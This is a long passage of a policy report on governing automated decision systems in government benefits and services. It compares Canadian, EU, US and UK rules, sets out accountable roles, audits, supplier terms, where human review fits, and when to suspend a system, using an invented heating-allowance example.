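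From Level II upwards, experts must review the system and the department's assessment of it before launch. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they first check the assessment's answers against the documents to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should wait for the department to deal with them before continuing, because the level determines all the other requirements. Reviewers need at least five years' relevant work experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. They divide their findings into major and minor issues. The senior official responsible for the programme receives their report and the department's response before launch.

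This gives the department a reviewer who can ask where the 62nd point came from. Since 2023, the department has also had to publish the findings, in full or as a summary, before the system starts, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and the guide recommends but doesn't require experts from outside the department. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results, so they could miss an error that appears only when someone runs real cases. The department can also reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

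Level I does not require peer review, although a score that is too low would do the most to prevent outside review at that level. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage Employment Insurance workload gives a raw score of 30 with no deduction. This is 24% on the 2024 scale, and three more points would have put the tool in Level II. The form listed no requirement for peer review or for notice to clients. Officers recalculate a file if the client enquires, but a client who was not notified would have less reason to do so. The 2024 draft would have closed part of this gap by requiring a plain-language notice at every level.

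### High-risk, high-impact and significant decisions

The EU's AI Act starts from a list of high-risk uses. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The supplier assesses and documents whether its system is exempt, so the EU also relies on self-rating. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system and disregard or override its output, but the Act does not generally require a person to make the final decision.

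In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system stays in this category even if an official is also involved in the decision. At a minimum, agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight with a fail-safe, offer a way to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public.

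An agency that cannot meet these practices must stop using the system or obtain a waiver. Its own chief AI officer can grant one in writing for a particular use, if compliance would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer reports the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency publishes a summary. Canada sends such requests outside the department. After two senior departmental officials approve an exception, it goes to a government-wide architecture review board. (The Canada Revenue Agency needs no exception, because its own statute keeps it outside the directive.)

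American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. It is unclear how well they did, because the evidence is scattered across inventories and waiver summaries that each agency writes about itself. An agency can also avoid the practices by concluding that a system's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

In the UK, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing the widow's allowance clearly qualifies, while the ICO gives a video service's recommendation of what to watch next as an example that usually doesn't. The ICO also warns that similar decisions made at scale can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. An organisation could safely treat these people differently only if it could reliably tell them apart. The law firm Wiggin describes the ICO's proposed meaning of "decision"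 as expansive, because it includes conclusions that merely influence what happens next. Under that meaning, a fraud flag could be a decision, but the safeguards would still apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved.

| Test | Trigger | Who applies it | Human control that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Levels III and IV | Score above 50% | The department, with peer review | A person makes the final decision |
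| EU, high-risk | A listed use that influences decisions | The supplier | People can oversee the system and override it |
| US, high-impact | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The agency | Oversight, a fail-safe and an appeal, unless waived |
| UK, significant decision | Significant effect and no meaningful human involvement | The organisation using the system | A person intervenes if the applicant asks |

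These tests treat the fraud flag on the widow's claim very differently. The European Commission classes the flagging tool as high-risk even though a case handler takes over the check. An American agency could argue that the handler's findings, rather than the flag, were the principal basis for the refusal. In the UK, the rules on solely automated decisions would not apply if the handler's involvement was real. A Canadian department would have to score the tool whatever the handler did.

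The EU and American tests also cover only AI and exclude software that simply follows rules people wrote, so neither would have applied to Robodebt's averaging program. Canada's directive would probably have covered it, because the program replaced the judgement of compliance officers. But a department scoring it would have had very little to enter under "algorithm".

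## Assigning roles and decision-making authority

An agency must put people in control of a system rated high impact, but it still has to choose those people and decide what each may do. If nobody has written down who may change the cut-off for the heating allowance's fraud flag, anyone with access to the settings can change it, and no particular person has to justify the new cut-off to the households whose payments it delays.

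### Eight roles and their limits

The accountable official is the named senior official who answers for the system's use and approves its operation. Under this official, a system owner runs the system day to day, and a model or rules owner is responsible for the scoring model, the cut-offs, the matching tolerance and the coded version of the law. The delegate holds the legal power to decide a claim, and the reviewer examines the system's result before or after it takes effect. A records manager sets what the agency keeps and for how long. An internal auditor checks the others' work and reports to the head of the agency. The supplier builds or runs some of the software under contract.

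| Role | May approve | May change | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | Launch, and restart after a suspension | The conditions of use, such as the number of reviewers | The whole system |
| System owner | Repairs that leave results unchanged | Staffing and work queues | The whole system, at once, pending the accountable official's decision |
| Model or rules owner | Nothing alone | Rules, models and cut-offs, after approval | A release that fails its tests |
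| Delegate | One grant or refusal | The result of one case | One case |
| Reviewer | Nothing, unless also a delegate | The result of one case, if also a delegate | One case, by returning it |
| Records manager | The content of decision records | Retention periods, within the law | The deletion of records |
| Internal auditor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, but can report to the agency's head |
| Supplier | Nothing | Its own product, after the agency agrees | A faulty service, after telling the agency |

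The law limits what the reviewer can do, because under the invented Act only the Secretary and her delegates can decide a claim. A contractor's employee who reviewed the widow's file could only send the case back, even if certain that the income belonged to another woman. An agency that wants reviewers to override decisions has to make them delegates. The auditor does not approve anything, because she would later have to audit her own approval.

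Small agencies will combine some roles. For instance, the system owner might also own the rules. At an agency of any size, however, it would be a mistake to make the rules owner the internal auditor as well, or to let a supplier's staff control the settings when nobody in the agency understands them.

For the five decisions that cause most trouble, one workable division is this:

| Decision | Who proposes it | Whose check comes first | Who decides |
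|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | System owner | Lawyers, rules owner and records manager | Accountable official |
| Threshold change | Model or rules owner | System owner, on staff time; lawyers, on the law | Accountable official |
| Individual override | Reviewer | Nobody's | Delegate |
| Suspension | Anyone, including the supplier | Nobody's | System owner at once; only the accountable official can restart |
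| Publication of results | System owner | Internal auditor, against the records | Accountable official |

One official makes each decision, because when two officials sign, each can assume that the other did the checking. The most senior official decides threshold changes because they are policy choices, even though they look technical. If a lower cut-off produced 3,000 more fraud flags a year in the hypothetical allowance, reviewing them fully would occupy one more reviewer, so a data scientist who lowered it without asking the system owner would be creating work for someone else.

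Suspending the system has to be quicker than launching it. On the invented figures, and assuming 250 working days a year, the system wrongly refuses eight households a day, so waiting 20 working days for a committee could wrongly deny money to 160 households. Switching off the whole system would also be expensive, because about 33 reviewers would have to replace it. The system owner could instead suspend only the refusals and let the grants continue. Reviewing the 20,000 suspended cases a year would take 10,000 hours, or about seven reviewers.

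A senior official should decide on publication because whoever drafts a public statement may not know what the system does. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a trade news report on the Australian regulator's check of 23 agencies, describes one whose statement said it used no AI without human oversight while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be accurate if the calculator isn't AI, but a member of the public would be unlikely to guess that.

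### Whom the rules name

Canada's directive assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme and requires more senior approval at higher impact levels. This official usually controls the staff and budget as well as the software, and so can hire reviewers if the review is inadequate.

Australia's AI policy separates responsibility for AI from responsibility for the programme that uses it. Agencies had to designate accountable officials by 30 November 2024. The Australian National Audit Office noted in 2025 that they could choose one person or the chair of a body, or split the job among several officials. The tax office chose its Chief Data Officer. Services Australia, which pays most federal benefits, chose its general manager for telecommunication modernisation, automation and architecture. The accountable official at the Department of Social Services is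 its Chief Information Officer, according to the page *Department of Social Services* on APS AI Tracker, a website that uses a language model to summarise agencies' AI statements. These officials can answer for compliance with the AI policy, but someone else usually runs the benefit and appoints its delegates.

Version 2.0 of the policy, issued in December 2025, narrows this gap by requiring an accountable owner for each AI use case in scope. According to the ANAO's 2026 audit of the health department, the scope includes AI that materially influences administrative decisions about people. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to set up governance for their use cases. The policy still covers only AI, and the tax office doesn't count rules-based analytics as AI, so a program like Robodebt's could run there without a use-case owner.

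Under a separate government plan, agencies were to appoint Chief AI Officers by July 2026 to promote AI adoption. One person holding both jobs would have to encourage new systems and also stop bad ones. The Department of Social Services gives the two jobs to different people.

The EU's rules assign oversight to people much closer to the work. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an agency that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article does not specify their rank, and the agency can organise its own staff. The agency must also monitor the system, and must suspend use and inform the supplier if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. The agency itself bears these legal duties, and each member state decides how far regulators can fine its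 public bodies.

An agency could comply with Article 26 by training four case handlers, without needing a senior official's signature. A Canadian department could have an assistant deputy minister's signature but reviewers who cannot open the tax register. The widow needs both a trained overseer, who can spot the wrong income in her file, and a senior official, because only a senior official can order a tighter matching rule for everyone.

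### The moral crumple zone

Naming the people closest to the work as responsible can also harm them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

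One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent most of their working hours monitoring automation, suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and much of the commentary afterwards focused on their errors. Another is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed a valve had closed because a panel light had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

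A benefits agency can produce the same result by having an official sign the decision. In the invented example, the official who approved the refusal of the widow's claim in 3.6 minutes had no say over the matching tolerance or the decision to hire only four reviewers. Yet the official's name is on the refusal, and if a newspaper took up the case, the agency could truthfully reply that an official had approved it.

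In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in British local government, based on interviews about AI with 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff. People who worked on services for children with special educational needs described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for oversight and those with the authority or ability to act. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

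Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs planned a trial of a tool that reads claim documents, with trained delegates still making the decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The department described the trial in a February 2026 revision of its statement, which also dropped commitments to identify and mitigate risks and to monitor AI use. The department may well still do both, but the new text states the delegates' responsibility more clearly than the department's own.

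Defenders of named responsibility reply that it makes people more careful, even people with limited control. An experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000 supports this. It tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Volunteers worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Naming seems to affect senior people too. Britain began to hold named senior managers at banks responsible for particular areas in 2016, and about 95% of the firms that its banking regulator later surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This evidence is weaker, because firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that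 answer.

An interview by Lyu and colleagues supports the defenders of human review. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it described something completely different. Had she not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

But the social worker could compare the summary with an assessment she knew, and the volunteers in the experiment could check other instruments. Accountability made them use evidence that was already available to them. It cannot give the widow's delegate time to open the tax register, and if she fears blame for a wrong grant more than for a wrong refusal, it may make her more likely to accept the machine's refusals.

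So the agency should check that each named person has the powers their responsibility requires. The delegate can fairly answer for ignoring a letter in the file, the rules owner should explain a bad match, and the accountable official should answer for approving four reviewers when the work needed 33. Robodebt is a good argument for naming a senior official. If one had been required to certify each year that the scheme was lawful, she would have had a strong personal reason to ask for the final version of the 2018 legal advice, which the department left as a draft.

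### Audits of roles in practice

A February 2025 audit by the Australian National Audit Office found the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for AI only "partly effective". The tax office had not always defined who was responsible for its AI governance as a whole or for individual models. It had 43 AI models in production in May 2024, and as of August 74% of them lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The auditors found no evidence that it regularly monitored the performance of the 14 models it had deployed in the previous ten months.

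Some roles had little effect in practice. A panel that the office created in November 2021 to settle difficult questions of data ethics had not met by April 2024. Another committee was tasked with fulfilling the office's automation and AI strategy, but the office told the auditors that the committee had no formal role in the strategy. The office agreed to define accountabilities down to the level of each model and system.

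The office's list of systems was also incomplete. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had listed all its uses of AI. The following month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI models, since retired, to process 36 million documents, and in January 2025 it disclosed that it was still using commercial software that contained AI. An accountable official cannot answer for a system she has not been told about. The list also omitted how automated each system was. The office said that none of its 43 models made fully automated decisions, but 13 triggered automated actions, and seven of those selected cases for compliance action.

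Roles looked better in the ANAO's audit of the health department, published on 21 September 2026. Committees oversaw AI risks, the department had assigned responsibilities, and most staff had taken training. But nobody had properly assessed the legal, ethical, privacy or security risks of one system, which searched doctors' Medicare claims for fraud, before its launch. The ANAO also found deficiencies in the system's validation, approval and monitoring, though the system predated the government-wide rules for AI use cases.

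One of the system's six models used AI. The department replaced it with ordinary statistics in December 2025 because staff could not assess its alerts as fast as they arrived, which shows why an alert threshold needs an owner who also considers staffing. The model had contributed to eight referrals, worth an estimated A$5.2 million in potential fraud or non-compliance, but nobody compared its costs and benefits before dropping it. The department relied on the owner of each AI use case to evaluate it, and this model's owner apparently did little evaluation.

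The audit also showed that a strong forum can compel disclosure. The department declined to hand over some information voluntarily, citing privacy and secrecy law, but complied after the Auditor-General issued a statutory notice. An earlier audit found IP Australia's arrangements for using AI in its patent work largely effective, so not all Australian agencies handle this badly.

In Ontario, Canada, ministries submit a proposed AI project to an executive committee for endorsement and then to a second body for approval. The Auditor General's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the responsible ministry had set no roles, guidelines or deadlines for the tracking that should follow endorsement.

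New South Wales has the same problem with its AI registers as the tax office. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies with significant or potential AI use. All ten had registers, but four recorded only the AI that had gone through the state's formal assessment. Cyber Daily reported that auditors also found gaps in the state revenue agency's risk assessments for automated fines and debt work, including incomplete detail about controls. In the United States, the health department's inspector general opened an audit of AI governance in July 2026 that will test accountability controls, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework*.

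Auditors can more easily read a committee's charter than find out whether its members would refuse to approve a launch. The ANAO says it has so far audited governance while building the skills to test the tools themselves. An applicant can therefore learn little from a clean audit of roles about whether the matching works.

### Rights over the supplier's software

An agency remains accountable for decisions made with software it buys. *Accountability*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, advises agencies to define how the decision-maker keeps ultimate responsibility, including whether she can disregard the software's output and what acceptance tests each change must pass. She can exercise that responsibility only if the contract gives the agency the means.

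To inspect the product, the agency needs its rules, cut-offs, test reports and a description of the training data, with permission to show them to auditors and courts. Staff also need to test it by running cases of their own choosing through the version in use. The agency needs to receive and store every released version with its settings. Otherwise, if the supplier updated the matching tool in February, an appeal officer in April could not rerun the widow's January decision. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test such systems, including all released versions of proprietary components, and to let outside parties audit them.

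Suppliers that run language models as online services may refuse to hand over the model and may retire old versions. An agency can insist on advance notice of retirements and keep the inputs, outputs and version name, but it can't be sure of reproducing an old result. This is a reason to buy a different kind of system for the highest-impact decisions.

Refusals to disclose have led to lawsuits. In Houston, a school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed, because without the formula they could not check whether their scores were right.

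In its submission to the government's consultation on automated decisions, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) identified a gap in freedom of information law. The law requires agencies to secure access to a contractor's documents only where the contractor provides a service to the public on the agency's behalf, so it may not cover a contractor that sells an agency a risk rating for use in a decision. The OAIC suggested that contracts should require suppliers to monitor outputs, preserve access to the system, maintain audit logs and report incidents.

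Few agencies seem to bargain for such terms. Only one of the ten New South Wales agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. English councils may lack the bargaining power. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that a handful of specialist firms dominate the market and that councils are "sort of at the mercy of vendors".

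Central purchasing gives the buyer more bargaining power, but the buyer has to use it. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 suppliers of software that turns a medical consultation into notes. A presence in Ontario counted for 30% of the score and the accuracy of the notes for 4%. The pass mark was 371 out of 530, with no minimum on any criterion, so a bidder with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could have passed with 437 points.

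The agency in effect let the suppliers assess themselves. Eleven of the 20 supplied no third-party audit report or security certification, but all 20 passed after declaring that they held the necessary documents. The suppliers produced their sample notes offline from two recordings, so they could have run the software several times and sent the best attempt. Even so, evaluators found that 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The Auditor General of Ontario criticised the government for relying on self-attestation.

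Agencies also outsource the assessment of applicants. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, and an outside company wrote the software. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the company had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes problems and had miscoded cerebral palsy. Hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. State officials struggled to explain the cuts, and the errors came to light during a lawsuit, when the academic who designed the original algorithm examined the results.

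Any agency that buys its assessments needs at least one employee who can redo them by hand. In the hypothetical allowance, fully reviewing 200 refusals that the agency picked itself would take 100 hours, about a fifteenth of a reviewer's year. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer should find about 20 wrong refusals.

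## Choosing where people intervene

A delegate can change only the results that reach her, and only while a change still helps. In the invented heating allowance example, the wrong income was already in the widow's file when officials checked the fraud flag and the refusal. An agency can also put people at other steps, and which steps it chooses often matters more than how many reviewers it has.

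### Eight intervention points

All the hours in this table are invented, like the allowance itself.

| Intervention point | Can catch | Misses | Cost for the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of rules and thresholds | An unlawful rule or careless cut-off, for everyone at once | Errors in one person's data | A few days of legal and senior time per change |
| Correction of input data | A wrong match or an outdated income | A wrong rule applied to correct data | 400 hours, if 4,000 matches are doubtful and each takes 6 minutes |
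| Routing of unusual cases | Circumstances that the rules' authors foresaw | Unusual cases that look ordinary | 1,500 hours for 3,000 hardship claims |
| Review before a decision | Errors visible in the file | Errors the reviewer has no time or evidence to see | 10,000 hours for refusals, 50,000 for all cases |
| Pause between decision and effect | Errors the applicant notices | Applicants who don't open or understand the notice | Delay, plus staff time for replies |
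| Sampled checks afterwards | Patterns, and the overall error rate | Nearly all individual errors | 2,000 hours for 5% of grants |
| Review on request | Errors that somebody disputes | Everyone who gives up | 1,000 hours for 2,000 requests |
| Suspension of the whole system | A fault that affects many cases | Faults nobody has noticed | Up to 400 applications a working day without a decision |

Approving a rule takes the least staff time per error, because one correction fixes every case. Suppose a loose matching tolerance caused 600 of the 2,000 wrong refusals. One refusal in ten is wrong and each file takes half an hour to review, so reviewers spend five hours for each wrong refusal they find. Finding those 600 would take 3,000 hours a year. The rules owner could prevent most of these refusals by tightening one setting, although clerks would then have to match more records by hand. But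 an approver sees rules and test results, so could not have known that the widow shares a surname with a better-paid woman.

The agency could have caught that error by showing the widow the income it had found and asking whether it was hers. Under Robodebt, people were also asked about mismatched income, but a failure to reply was treated as proof of a debt. If an applicant doesn't answer, the case should go to a person.

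Routing works only if someone has predicted what unusual cases will look like, and nothing in the widow's file marked the match as doubtful. A cruder rule, which requires less prediction, would have a person read every application in which the applicant has typed an explanation. That would have helped the widow if she had mentioned living on her pension alone, but it would also send staff thousands of irrelevant comments.

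A pause is most useful when the agency is about to stop a payment somebody already receives, because the recipient keeps the money while objecting. It is hard to justify for new grants. Holding all 80,000 for ten days would delay 78,400 correct payments so that staff could try to stop 1,600 wrong ones. Review on request takes little staff time because the applicant does the first part of the work. But if only one in ten of the 2,000 wrongly refused households asked for a review, the agency would correct at most 200 of those errors, even if it handled every review correctly.

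### Ranking and triage are decisions too

If an agency ranks its cases and runs out of time or money partway down the list, the people at the bottom never get a decision that anyone could check. The agency hasn't refused them, so they have no notice to dispute.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating a scarce resource. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the budget runs out. In the category where it runs out, each person's chance of being served is the remaining budget divided by the number of people in that category. Everyone in a higher category is served, and no one in a lower category is. Under weighted shares, every category gets a fixed proportion of the budget.

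In the invented allowance, the scarce resource could be a reviewer's time for the 3,000 hardship claims. Suppose a scoring tool rates 600 claims as high need, 900 as medium and 1,500 as low. The reviewer has time to read 1,000 before the end of winter, or only 600 if she falls ill. The weighted shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. An applicant's chance of having a person read the claim is then:

| Need score | Applicants | Strict ranking, 1,000 reviews | Strict ranking, 600 reviews | Weighted shares, 1,000 reviews | Weighted shares, 600 reviews |
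|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Medium | 900 | 44% | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| Low | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 8% |

Scarcity can also widen the relative gap between groups that the ranking doesn't consider. Suppose the claims come equally from two districts, but the northern one has 400 of the high scores and 500 of the medium ones. With 1,000 reviews under strict ranking, a northern applicant has a 41% chance of being reviewed and a southern one 25%. With 600 reviews, the chances are 27% and 13%. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the northern applicant is now twice as likely to be reviewed, up from 1.6 times. Under weighted shares, the ratio is 1.4 with either budget. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. Their model is deliberately simple, with a single round of allocation. In a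 real queue, a reviewer might eventually reach a low-ranked claim, but a claim for a heating allowance could wait until April, when winter is over.

With 600 reviews, strict ranking is better than weighted shares if the scores are right, because weighted shares leave half the high-need claims unread in order to read 120 low-need ones. The agency can't tell whether the scores are right without reading some low-scored claims. If it kept 100 of the 1,000 reviews for low-scored claims drawn at random, each low-scored applicant would have about a 7% chance of having their claim read, and the agency would learn how often the tool gives low scores to people in real hardship.

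When the list selects people for fraud checks, a high place on it is harmful. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's main benefits ministry, is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff decide every case, and the department keeps some of the selection criteria secret. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. About four in five people reviewed therefore go through the process although their payments are correct, and an official who clears them can't undo the stress.

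Ranking can also direct help. Another DWP model finds child maintenance arrangements that are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. To identify the families the model missed, the department would have to follow cases it had scored as safe.

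### What each staffing level buys

For the decision stage, the agency can compare three levels of review. The figures below are invented and based on the optimistic assumption that a reviewer recognises every error in the files she opens.

| Cases reviewed | Hours a year | Reviewers | Wrong refusals seen | Wrong grants seen | Wrong grants unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 50,000 | 33 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
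| The 20,000 refusals | 10,000 | 7 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Refusals and a random 5% of grants | 12,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 80 | 1,520 |

Increasing the number of reviewers from eight to 33 would reveal 1,520 more wrong grants and take 38,000 more hours, or 25 hours for each wrong grant found. Finding a wrong refusal takes five hours, because refusals are five times as likely to be wrong. Unless the allowance is worth more than 25 hours of a reviewer's pay, checking every grant costs more than it saves.

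The eighth reviewer is worth having even though she would find only 80 wrong grants. Her 4,000 random files would let the agency estimate the error rate among grants to within about 0.4 percentage points, which means roughly 1,250 to 1,950 wrong grants a year. A 1% sample would take 400 hours, but the range would widen to between 800 and 2,400. With no sample, the rate could double without anyone noticing, since few people complain about money they shouldn't have received.

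The sample must be random to give that rate. Reviewing only suspicious grants would find more errors per hour but would give little information about the rest. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, measures its improper payments by reviewing a random sample of claims. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the 2026 rate for traditional Medicare as 7.3%, or $34 billion. Some of that is missing paperwork for legitimate care, so reviewers also need to record why a payment was improper.

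### Software that may grant but not refuse

The option with seven reviewers is a form of one-sided automation, in which software may grant a claim but only a person may refuse it. The usual argument is that a wrong refusal harms someone who may have no other money, while a wrong grant costs the agency a sum it can bear. That is mostly right, although an agency that later reclaims a wrong grant leaves the applicant in debt for the agency's mistake. One-sided rules also don't protect a household that the software grants too little, unless the agency counts a partial grant as a refusal.

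Medicare began a large test of the design in January 2026. Under a pilot called WISeR, doctors in six states ask a private technology company to approve certain procedures in advance, such as steroid injections for back pain. If a doctor doesn't ask, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lets the companies approve requests with software but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If Medicare then denies the claim for payment, the usual appeal rights apply.

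The weak point is that the clinician works for a company that CMS pays a share of the savings from care Medicare does not pay for. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes that the companies have no incentive to refuse requests because it monitors refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot. CMS's own actuary disagreed, warning that companies keeping up to 25% of the savings had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that deters only refusals that somebody is likely to appeal.

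The rule on refusals also does not help a patient whose request is still waiting. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, described letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to make an initial decision within three. In Washington State, 16 hospitals told their association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. These delays did not necessarily involve a refusal by a clinician.

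Cohen (2026) concluded in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the pilot had caused widespread delays and denials and led to reports of harm to patients. She based this on about 1,000 pages of CMS records and writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued for them. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which cover only the first three months and don't establish that patients lost care they needed. Two companies blamed the rushed start.

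The pilot has reduced treatment, but nobody yet knows whether it cut the right treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). By June, use of steroid injections had fallen by 15.0% from earlier levels, and use of the other listed services by 19.5%. Some of this fall may come from doctors who decided not to request authorization, which would leave no refusals for a clinician to review.

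WISeR was still running in mid-November 2026. A House committee voted in June to bar funding for it, but that bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects another short extension into early 2027, which might again leave the pilot running. CMS plans to add services and exempt doctors with good records, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

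Another defect of one-sided automation is that when software handles the grants, reviewers know before opening a file that the software would have refused it. The DWP has tried to fix this in its Advances model, which scores requests from new Universal Credit claimants who need money before their first payment. Software approves requests that no fraud control marks as high risk, and an employee decides the flagged ones. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department mixes randomly chosen requests into the employee's queue and does not show the employee the risk score or reveal that the model sent the case.

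Officials running the invented allowance could copy this by putting its 4,000 random grants into the same queue as the refusals. One file in six would be a recommended grant, so a reviewer who assumed that every file was a refusal would be right five times out of six. This hides the recommendation poorly, but it gives her some reason to read the file.

The random requests also let the DWP compare the model with chance, and it reports that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud. Most flagged requests may still be honest. If 5% of random requests were fraudulent, for example, about 15% of flagged requests would be, and the other 85% would be honest. In its analysis for 2024–25, the department found that the model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, even though fewer of those flags proved correct. It promised to retrain the model. Flagged requests that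 staff went on to approve had a median delay of one day, but the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected people waited for money they needed at once.

The model's status in 2026 is hard to establish. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record published in December 2025, describes it as in operation but withholds the number of people it scores. Asked in Parliament how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, a minister gave no figures and replied on 22 October 2026 that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This can be true even if the model is in operation, because a request for an advance is not a claim and a check before payment is not necessarily an investigation.

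The department is meanwhile adding new flags. In October it issued its first notice requiring banks to identify benefit recipients who may have too much in savings or may have stayed abroad too long. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, DWP promises to run a limited trial first and not to decide entitlement on a flag alone.

### When to stop the system

A benefits agency should write down its reasons for stopping a system before launch, because the people running it will later have reasons to wait. For the invented allowance, a workable set might be:

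| Trigger | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A court ruling, new law or legal advice puts a rule in doubt | Every result that depends on the rule | Cases the rule doesn't touch |
| More than 104 refusals in a day | Refusals, unless the system owner finds an innocent cause that day | Grants |
| A register fails or sends outdated records | Matching, and refusals based on it | Grants that need no new match |
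| Refusals wait more than five working days for a reviewer | New fraud flags, which lengthen the queue | Grants and human review |
| The live settings differ from the approved ones | The live version | The last approved version |

The figure of 104 comes from simple statistics. The system receives 400 applications a working day and refuses about 80. If applicants were much the same from day to day, chance alone would push refusals above 104 about once in three years. But a cold spell or a newspaper article changes who applies, so a high count should prompt an urgent check before anyone stops anything.

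The legal trigger would have stopped Robodebt, but counting would not have, because the error was there from the first day and produced a steady flow of debts. The legal trigger would have required the agency to suspend the rule, or explain in writing why not, when a tribunal rejected its basis in 2017, more than two years before the government stopped relying on averages alone.

The people who can stop a system should not earn money from keeping it running. The WISeR companies do, so CMS has to hold the power to stop the system. In practice, CMS escalated in steps. When the Ohio company's online portal missed its January opening date, CMS allowed another month. When the portal missed that date too, CMS demanded a correction plan and threatened to withhold payments.

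If CMS removed a company, Medicare could go back to paying for most of these procedures without advance approval, as it did until January. The DWP could not return to its old system as easily. Until it began using the model and other data checks, it required every claimant to attend an appointment before receiving an advance. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and without the model it would have to rely on its other fraud controls, bring back appointments or accept more fraud.

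If the heating allowance's matching tool fails, the agency's fallback depends on how many reviewers it already has. Eight reviewers can fully examine 96 cases a working day. If a fault made every result suspect, all 400 daily applications would need full review, and 6,080 households would be waiting after 20 working days. The agency could instead make provisional payments to households that qualified last winter. If 280 of the 400 daily applicants were in that group, reviewers would have 120 new cases a day, and the backlog after 20 days would be 480.

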